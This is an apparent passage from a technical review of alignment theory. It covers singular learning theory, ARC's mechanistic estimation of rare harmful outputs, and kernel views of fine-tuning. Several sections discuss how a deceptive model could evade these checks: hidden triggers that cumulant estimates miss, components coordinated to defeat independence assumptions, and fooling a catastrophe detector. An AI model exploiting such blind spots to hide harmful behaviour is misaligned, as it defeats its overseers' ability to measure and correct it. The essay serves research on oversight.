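| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple solution |
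| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | about 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

This is a Bayesian phase transition. Both terms change smoothly, but the odds depend exponentially on their difference, so most of the switch happens within a few hundred examples. The smaller terms in the formula also affect when the switch happens. If they add 3 to the free energy of the complex solution, the switch moves to about 4,510 examples.

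Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training may favour a simpler solution over the aligned one, and the formula makes this worry precise. If both solutions fit the training distribution equally well, the loss gap is zero, and the formula favours the simpler one however much data we add from that distribution.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody can calculate $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. The procedure has five steps.

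1. Start from the trained weights $w^*$ and record their loss $L_n(w^*)$.
2. Define a distribution over nearby weights, proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\}$. The factor $\beta=1/\log n$ softens the effect of the loss, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of a pull back towards $w^*$.
3. Draw samples from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small random batch, adds the pull towards $w^*$ and then adds random noise.
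4. Discard the early samples, taken before the loss has settled, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Compute $\hat\lambda=n\beta\,[\text{average loss}-L_n(w^*)]$.

With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If the trained loss is 0.20 and the average loss of the samples is 0.23, the estimate is about 33. We can check the formula on the one-weight cases without the pull. For the loss $w^2$, the average of $w^2$ under $e^{-n\beta w^2}$ is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is exactly 1/2. For the loss $w^4$, it is exactly 1/4.

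Deep linear networks allow a better test because their learning coefficients are known even when the networks are large. Their loss is highly degenerate because many combinations of layers have the same product. Aoyagi derived a formula that gives their learning coefficient from the layer widths and the rank of the product. Lau and colleagues generated 545 such networks at random, in six size classes from roughly a thousand weights to roughly 100 million, and ran 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps on each. The estimates followed the true values closely across the whole range, including when SGD had found the solution, as in practice.

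This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, although the networks have no nonlinearity. Lau and colleagues' advice on tuning the sampler also comes largely from deep linear networks, where they could check the result against the correct answer, which nobody can do for a language model.

For ordinary networks, they could only compare LLC estimates with one another. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was already near zero. So the estimate reflects a difference between solutions that the training loss doesn't show.

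### How the sampling can fail

SGLD can give a wrong estimate without any obvious sign. If its steps are too small, the samples stay too close to the trained weights and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run diverge. The sampler can also move into a region with lower loss than the trained weights, and then the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A stronger pull toward the trained weights prevents this, but if the pull is too strong, the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent runs from the image experiments by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves.

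In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) argue that existing convergence guarantees for samplers such as SGLD rely on assumptions that degenerate losses probably violate. Instead of trying to sample the whole posterior, they propose testing how well a sampler captures the shape of the loss near one solution. On their benchmark, a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight did best. It recovered useful local information in models of up to about 100 million parameters, which are thousands of times smaller than today's large language models.

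SGLD needs care even with small models. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning to be numerically stable. Exact calculation avoids this problem, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but only for models with two weights.

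### Polygons in a small autoencoder

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) contains the most precise test of a predicted transition. The network is trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them, with only one of the six nonzero at a time. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane. The solutions include a regular pentagon of arrows, which represents five of the inputs and ignores the sixth, and a regular hexagon, which represents all six.

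Chen and colleagues derived the loss and the LLC of both shapes. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three numbers, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC, which accounts for the increase of 1.5.

The two-term formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant of about 2.75, because the prior favours small weights and the hexagon's are larger, and this raised the prediction to 601. They then sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of $n$, and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

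This counts as a prediction because the calculation uses no posterior samples. But it is less impressive than the match between 601 and 600–700 suggests, because the constant accounts for about a quarter of the predicted number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are poorly understood and that they assumed the main contribution comes from the prior. For these shapes, counting the free directions gives the same coefficients, so the algebraic geometry wasn't needed to find them.

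Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-sided solution to make transitions easier to see. In a minority of 30 runs, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly to another. The plateaus matched solutions they had already classified, and the estimated LLC rose at every drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". SLT had suggested which solutions would matter and that complexity would rise, but it did not predict when the drops would come.

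### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression. They estimated the LLC at many points during training and divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched these stages.

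The language model trained in five stages. In the first it learned which tokens commonly follow which, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. In the third and fourth it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Most stages matched a change that researchers could interpret, and training runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tried measures based on the curvature of the loss, but these did not show the same clear boundaries.

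Hoogland and colleagues described the stages after observing them, rather than predicting their number, timing or content. They present the Bayesian theory as an analogy that motivated their method. Researchers had already found induction circuits in this kind of model. In some stages the LLC fell, although under the simple trade-off complexity rises as loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues note that other dynamics are possible when the smaller terms matter. That may be right, but a theory that allows both rises and falls is harder to test.

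Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a network that generalises and then stops generalising. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs generated by one hidden linear rule, and the network predicts each output from the pairs before it. The rules come either from a fixed list of $M$, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, or from an unlimited supply. The network can do well either by using ridge regression, which works for any linear rule, or by memorising the list and working out which rule fits the pairs so far. Before the first pair, ridge regression predicts zero, while the memorising solution predicts from the average of its stored rules.

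Memorising gives the lowest loss on the training distribution for any finite $M$. Yet for intermediate values of $M$, transformers with 2.65 million parameters first approached ridge regression and later moved towards memorising, while their error on new rules fell and then rose. The free energy formula offers an explanation for this shift. Ridge regression is simpler but slightly less accurate, so training should favour it early and memorising later. The formula also suggests why networks stay with ridge regression when $M$ is very large. As $M$ grows, the two solutions make nearly the same predictions, so the loss gap shrinks and the switch moves to a larger $n$.

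Carroll and colleagues report that LLC estimates for the two solutions support this account. But they were explaining an effect that Panwar and colleagues had already reported, and they did not predict the step at which a network would switch from one solution to the other. The result should still interest alignment researchers, because a developer who tested such a network halfway through training would conclude that it generalised well.

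### Stages in reinforcement learning

Until recently this theory covered only learning from fixed examples. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended it to agents that learn from reward. They replace the loss with regret, here the gap between an agent's expected return and the best possible. They prove that a generalised posterior over policies obeys $F_n\approx nG_n+\lambda\log n$, where $G_n$ is the estimated regret after $n$ episodes.

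The proof assumes that no episode can have a higher return than the best expected return from its starting point. This is true if the environment has no randomness and the model can represent an optimal policy. A bet that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise violates this assumption, because the expected return is 0.5 but a winning episode returns 1.

Elliott and colleagues used the theorem to derive two predictions for ordinary deep reinforcement learning: regret should fall in sudden steps between plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each step. They tested these predictions in an 11-by-11 grid where a mouse looks for cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. The agent was a 15-layer convolutional network, and they could calculate its regret exactly because the environment has only 14,520 states.

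Training typically passed through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average LLC estimates in the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

Both predictions held, and the paper derives them from the theorem before describing the test. But they are only qualitative, and researchers had already seen stages in reinforcement learning and opposing staircases in supervised learning. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for the 25 runs to maximise the number with two transitions, and with some other settings the agent skipped the middle phase. Late in the final phase, the LLC estimate drifted down while the policy hardly changed, so a change in the LLC does not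 always mean a change in behaviour.

The middle phase is a simple example of a misaligned policy, because a mouse whose training stopped there would go to the corner instead of the cheese. By the formula, such a policy beats the intended one whenever its LLC is lower by more than $\frac{n}{\log n}$ times the gap in regret. For a million episodes and a gap of 0.001, that threshold is about 72. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the gap is zero, and earlier experiments found that agents trained this way learn to go to the corner.

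### Posteriors and gradient descent

SLT describes Bayesian posteriors, but developers train with gradient descent, so its predictions may not carry over. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transitions in the posterior have no necessary relation to transitions during training. With 1,000 examples, their formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, but they never saw SGD move from one to the other. They suggest that the move may just be very unlikely at any single step.

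They reply to the objection with a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD jumps between two solutions, the posterior also switches between them at some sample size, but not every Bayesian switch has to appear in SGD. Their analysis of the jumps they observed mostly agreed with this, though two cases were inconclusive.

The opposing staircases are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they look. Deep linear networks also move from simple solutions to complex ones, but they do so because strong modes grow faster than weak ones, with no posterior involved. In the SGD runs of Chen and colleagues, the dataset was fixed at 1,000 examples, so the posterior did not change while the network jumped. Elliott and colleagues get round this by treating the number of episodes used so far in training as $n$, but they describe the exact relation between the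 two as an open problem. To favour the Bayesian explanation over the dynamical one, researchers would have to use losses and LLCs to predict when an SGD transition occurs, and none of these experiments does that.

Such a forecast is also difficult in practice, because the formula needs the loss and LLC of the next solution, and the estimator works only on weights we already have. Chen and colleagues could calculate the switch because they had a list of the polygons. Without such a list for a language model, a developer can use the LLC to notice a change during training, which was the original hope of developmental interpretability, but can't predict what the change will be.

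### Does the theory assume the simplicity it should explain?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that a preference for a low LLC does not explain why networks learn simple functions. The LLC measures how much volume a solution occupies in a given model's weight space. Saying that Bayesian learning prefers solutions with more volume is close to a tautology, and it does not explain why those solutions are the ones we would call simple.

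Lau and colleagues accept this and give an example that makes the point very well. Let $f_1$ be the identity function, let $f_2$ be a random lookup table, and let a model with one weight between 0 and 1 mix them:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Near $w=0$, where the model is the random lookup table, the loss grows as $w^{16}$ and the LLC is 1/16. Near $w=1$, where the model is the identity, the LLC is 1/2. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1 and the tolerance is $10^{-8}$, the lookup table occupies about 32% of the range of $w$ and the identity about 0.001%.

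They reply that the example is contrived. In a real network, they argue, the weights are more like a program's source code than a dial between two ready-made functions, so a low LLC might correspond to a short program after all, a possibility they leave to future work. In the discussion beneath Skalse's post, a defender of SLT is more confident, but still concedes that several points lack a satisfactory mathematical treatment. I think Skalse is right about what the theory proves so far. Counting arguments leave open what to count, and SLT answers that question only for Bayesian learning and a chosen prior. It does not show whether an honest model or a deceptive one has the lower LLC, and nobody has measured this.

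### Infinite data and finite networks

The free energy formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data. For example, a model with one weight and the loss $w^4+0.0001\,w^2$ has a true LLC of 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But at a loss tolerance of 0.0001, $w$ can be as large as 0.1, where the first term dominates, so the volume behaves as if the LLC were 1/4. The theorem's value of 1/2 becomes accurate only with well over 100 million examples. An estimate made with 10,000 examples would be close to 1/4, which is more useful at that sample size but isn't the quantity in the theorem.

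With many weights, such errors can add up. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* grants that SLT is eventually exact for any fixed network, but argues that its error at finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a theory, with experiments, that is closer to mean-field theory than to SLT. In this theory, a trained network behaves to first order as if each neuron's input weights were drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The free energy then depends on the number of neurons and on that distribution, rather than on a basin around a singular point.

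Defenders answer that experiments have to determine whether the limit is a good guide at a given $n$. This is reasonable, and Chen and colleagues tested it for a network with 18 parameters. The deep linear experiments don't settle it for larger networks, because they compare estimated coefficients with true ones and don't check whether the formula predicts which solution the posterior concentrates around.

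### Extending the theory beyond the training distribution

Like the classical bounds, standard SLT assumes that all the data are independent draws from one source. A solution's behaviour on other inputs affects its free energy only through the volume of parameter space it occupies.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to remove this restriction. He derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks, and this bound also holds when inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. He also connects SLT to algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs.

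The classic bound in that field assumes that the prior gives probability $p$ to weights that make the right predictions on every input that will occur. Over any sequence of inputs, the learner's total extra loss compared with those weights is then at most $\log(1/p)$. This is because the learner averages over all weights, so the probability it gives to the right answers is at least $p$ times the probability that the good weights give them. The inputs don't have to come from one distribution.

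If $p$ is $2^{-1000}$, the total extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. But the bound does not limit when the learner incurs this loss. Giving the right answer a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of loss, so the learner could make 50 such errors, and all of them could come just after deployment, when it first receives inputs on which two well-fitting solutions disagree. The classic bound also assumes that the learner receives the right answer after each prediction and updates on it, which a deployed model with fixed weights does not do.

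## Estimating how often a network produces a rare output

Once a model's weights are fixed, the developer wants to know how often this particular network will do something harmful.

Suppose a network produces a harmful output once per billion requests on average. A million tests would then have a 99.9% chance of finding no harmful outputs, but a service handling 100 million requests a day would produce one about every ten days. If a million tests find none, we can rule out only rates above about three in a million, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a billion at the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a harmful output, using inputs drawn from the same distribution as real use.

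ARC hopes to avoid this cost with mechanistic estimates, which come from the network's weights. It calls their use on rare outputs low-probability estimation.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a catastrophe detector $C$, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Suppose $C$ returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each condition has probability $10^{-6}$, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Finding this by running the whole system would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately with about three million samples in total. (A million samples per condition gives a very rough estimate, since each would occur about once. Getting each rate to within 10% would take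 about 300 million samples in total, which is still tiny next to $10^{18}$.)

The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If a model had learned to satisfy the second and third conditions whenever the first held, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A deceptive model might well coordinate its parts in this way, so an estimator has to justify the independence assumption from the network's structure. The estimate also depends on the detector, which ARC acknowledges a smarter model could fool. The calculation would then give the rate of detected catastrophes, which could be much lower than the true rate.

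### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle: given suitable advice about a network, a mechanistic estimate can do at least as well as random sampling, in mean squared error, for the same amount of computation. In the precise version, the network $M_\theta(c,x)$ takes two inputs, a context $c$ and an ordinary input $x$. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$ a piece of advice $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$

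$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, and $G$ may take only about as long as running the network that many times. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a variance of 1, sampling uses 10,000 inputs and is typically off by 0.01. The context $c$ prevents the advice $\pi$ from simply containing the answer, because no short advice can list the answers for every possible $c$.

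The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has not formally defined this word, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as stated. Roughly, it means that the estimator must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a preliminary argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further advice would give $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because nothing shows that the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, the advice should include the reason.

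The conjecture is still bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would imply we can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, given a record of how they were trained.

Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero already has a tiny squared error when an event is very rare. If the probability is $10^{-9}$, the squared error is $10^{-18}$, and sampling needs at least a billion samples to beat that. On any smaller budget, an estimator could match sampling by always answering zero, and a developer would learn nothing from it. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on all networks would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, such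 as trained networks.

### Cumulant propagation through a random network

ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation, which computes a summary of the distribution of activations one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. Wu and colleagues apply it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The weights are random with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator takes one particular set of weights and averages over inputs, whereas infinite-width theories usually average over random weights.

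Begin with one ReLU unit whose input $Z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The unit outputs zero half the time, so its mean output is

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399\,\sigma$$

In the first layer, $Z$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, so it is exactly Gaussian. Its variance is the sum of the unit's squared weights, which is about 2, and the mean output is about 0.56. At a width of 256, the variance differs between units by about 0.18, and the estimator uses each unit's actual variance.

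The inputs to the second layer no longer have mean zero. Each is a weighted sum of 256 outputs averaging about 0.56, and for random weights this sum has a typical size of 0.8. If $Z$ has mean $\mu$, the mean output of a ReLU becomes

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A unit with $\mu=0.8$ and a variance of 1.36 has a mean output of about 0.97, and one with $\mu=-0.8$ and the same variance has a mean output of about 0.17. Repeating this at each layer gives an estimate of the network's mean output.

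One problem at finite width is that units in the same layer are correlated because they share inputs. In the first layer at width 256, the covariance between two units' inputs has a typical size of 0.125. The estimator therefore tracks the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as well as the means. Applying a weight matrix $W$ changes $\Sigma$ to exactly $W\Sigma W^\top$. A ReLU layer multiplies the covariance of units $i$ and $j$ by approximately $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)\,\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma_j)$, which is 1/4 when both means are zero. A covariance of 0.125 then becomes about 0.031, and including the next term in the series would change this by only 2%.

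The same shortcut is inaccurate for a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself. When the input variance is 2, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.68. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues calculate the variances exactly and use the approximation only for covariances between different units. They generalise this correction to higher orders. When they removed the correction and a related adjustment, the mean squared error no longer fell as width increased.

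The other problem is that the inputs to later layers are only approximately Gaussian. A sum of many random terms is close to Gaussian, but with 256 terms some difference remains. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure this difference, beginning with skewness, because they are zero for a Gaussian. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their covariances. Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to some order $K$, and for a fixed depth the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$.

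Higher-order cumulants take more computation. At width 256 there are 65,536 covariances and almost 17 million third-order cumulants, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues found a factorised way to store the high-order cumulants that reduces the running time by a factor of about $n$.

They prove that, with this improvement, the method achieves a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem holds for a fixed depth, a small enough $\varepsilon$ and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

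### Comparison with sampling

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, averaging over five random seeds. They obtained the true means from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of their method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Results were similar for GELU and tanh activations.

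These comparisons count operations. When measured by running time, the method often does worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised, which seems reasonable for a first demonstration.

Depth is a more serious weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, so doubling the depth with $K=3$ would multiply the error by eight. Sampling has no such problem. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a public contest to find better algorithms, with any method allowed. In the first phase, on networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. AIcrowd made the second phase's networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods,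 and submissions close on 17 October 2026. One new mechanistic entry reduced the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% at the last layer, but its error was still about eight times that of a carefully chosen set of sample points. (These figures come second-hand, from jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with the help of a language model.)

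ARC has also studied simpler random problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling on most of these problems, but do worse on one, estimating the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

### Rare events and training on the estimate

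To test low-probability estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. They estimated this probability with third-order cumulants, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

With that many samples, an event of probability two in a million usually doesn't occur, so the estimate is zero. About once in a hundred attempts it does occur, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The typical error of sampling is therefore around ten times the true probability. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at this level. Down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million, it beat every alternative, including methods that fit a curve to the sampled values and extrapolate into the tail. At lower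 probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

This result is the most relevant to safety because the advantage over sampling grows as the event gets rarer. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, reports that white-box methods, which use a network's internals, also beat naive sampling in ARC's earlier experiments. However, the random-network test did not reach the one-in-a-billion case, and the rare event it used was a large value, not a learned behaviour.

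Because the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, a developer could also train on it. Ordinary SGD might never sample a rare catastrophe, in which case the training loss would not penalize it. An estimate that included the catastrophe's probability would provide a gradient for reducing that probability, even if the catastrophe never happened in training.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small problem, training a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, both with four hidden layers. Training on the mechanistic estimate worked, but it was slightly less efficient than SGD with a similar amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimate gets worse as training makes the weights less random. They also note that its errors are systematic, whereas SGD's random errors can average out over many steps. The experiment didn't include a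 rare event, so the claimed safety benefit remains untested.

### Why trained weights are harder

The method works on random networks because sums of many unrelated terms are nearly Gaussian, but training creates related terms. Suppose 100 units in a layer all learn to output 1 when the input contains a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, and 0 otherwise. A unit in the next layer that adds up their outputs and fires if the total exceeds 50 will fire with probability $10^{-6}$.

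The total has a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold of 50 is 500 standard deviations above the mean, so the Gaussian estimate of the probability of firing is practically zero. Adding the third cumulant doesn't help, even though the total is extremely skewed, because the formula multiplies the correction by the Gaussian density at the threshold, which is also practically zero. Hidden triggers are a standard worry about deceptive models, and an estimate based on low-order cumulants would miss this one.

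ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would update the advice after each step of training, so that it always identifies which high-order departures from a Gaussian the estimator should track. In the example, the advice would include the fact that the 100 units share a trigger. ARC suggests the advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, which would amount to compressing the weights.

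ARC doubts that the suggestion works as it stands. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its weights. The important structure could then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights would not reveal it.

Cryptography also gives a reason to build up the advice during training rather than by analysing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting them would be no more useful than running the network. A researcher at ARC describes watching the training process as the way to avoid this obstacle. The researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which advice about structure is needed,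 and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the distribution of real inputs, such as requests to a chatbot. ARC would estimate that distribution from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically, reasoning that training might have shaped the model, but not the data, to fool its overseers. This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for attackers, who choose their inputs to make the model fail.

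### Small trained networks

ARC's first attempt to handle trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer and trains only the weights after that layer. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even here, because trained weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. Instead, the estimator represents the network's output (before a final activation function) as a polynomial in the inputs, with the coefficients given as advice. The output's cumulants are then an infinite sum over combinations of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For a hidden layer that is merely large, ARC has reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

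ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny, fully trained networks. The most studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The aim is to estimate the networks' accuracy from their weights.

| Sequence length | Weights | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | nearly 100% | much more efficient |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly equal |
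| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not competitive |

For the smallest network, ARC worked out that the choice between the two numbers depends on a function made of flat pieces. In the pieces where errors occur, the weights given to the two numbers agree to within about one part in 2,048. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples.

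Checking every piece soon becomes impractical because the number of pieces grows exponentially with sequence length. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. In the network with 432 weights, ARC found units that compute recognisable quantities, such as the largest number seen so far, but could not turn this partial understanding into a competitive estimate. ARC would regard success on that network as a major breakthrough. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights, so the programme is still far from working on them.

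### The no-coincidence conjecture

The programme is based on the belief that if a network does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it that can be written down. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a version of the principle precise enough to prove or refute.

A reversible circuit on $3n$ bits gives a different $3n$-bit output for each $3n$-bit input. The circuit is special if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. With $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should send about 1,024 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it sends none of them to such outputs is about $e^{-1024}$, or one in $10^{445}$. A special circuit therefore almost certainly has some structure that makes it special.

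The conjecture is that there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every special circuit, some advice makes the checker accept, while for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The checker is allowed to be wrong about the remaining 1%, because a perfect one would require short proofs of a kind that most complexity theorists think don't exist. Theorists have also looked for a version about neural networks. Wide random networks are a natural candidate if their activation function averages to zero on Gaussian inputs, as tanh does, because their outputs on different inputs are then nearly independent.

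If the conjecture is false, every efficient checker either rejects some special circuits whatever short advice it is given, or accepts too many ordinary ones. By analogy, a network could avoid harmful outputs on every test, or produce them in some rare situation, for no reason that an efficient algorithm could confirm. The conjecture's failure would remove much of the reason to believe the matching sampling principle, but would not strictly refute it, because the principle's estimator can use its advice without checking it. ARC might still succeed with trained networks, since the conjecture covers every special circuit, including ones that training would never produce.

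Proving the conjecture would not solve the practical problem either, because the conjecture is only that suitable advice exists. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, in which a second algorithm monitors training and produces the advice in about as long as training takes. A developer would then need roughly twice the usual training compute to produce a model whose rate of catastrophic outputs could be estimated.

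## Predicting what fine-tuning does to a language model

An estimate of how often a model does harm goes out of date as soon as someone changes the model's weights. Most such changes come from fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, so a theory of fine-tuning would cover much of current alignment practice. Such a theory should also be easier to find than a theory of pretraining, because fine-tuning changes the weights much less.

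### Near-linear training

If fine-tuning barely moves the weights, we can use the first-order expansion behind the NTK, with the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ in place of random ones. One gradient step on an example $x_u$ then changes the output on any other input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x_u)$$

where $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on $x_u$, and $K$ is the NTK at $\theta_0$.

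Suppose $f$ is the log-odds that a film review is positive. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer for one training review, so $\chi=-0.4$. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step on that review raises the log-odds by 0.08 for a similar review with $K=200$ and by 0.004 for an unrelated text with $K=10$. If $K$ stays fixed, we can add up such changes over the run and predict the fine-tuned model without training it.

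In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with roughly 100 million weights that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and phrased each task as filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" to complete "It was".

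Kernel regression with the pretrained kernel came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one set of film reviews, with 64 examples per class, it scored 89.2%, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning. On eight tasks, the fine-tuning run also looked like kernel training, but by a generous standard. A linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel could change by more than its own size. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

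They also proved a theorem about when to expect this behaviour. Suppose that, before any fine-tuning, $\chi$ shrinks to zero on every example of the task as the pretrained network gets wider. The model can then almost do the task already, so it needs only a small adjustment. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, fine-tuning becomes linear in the infinite-width limit.

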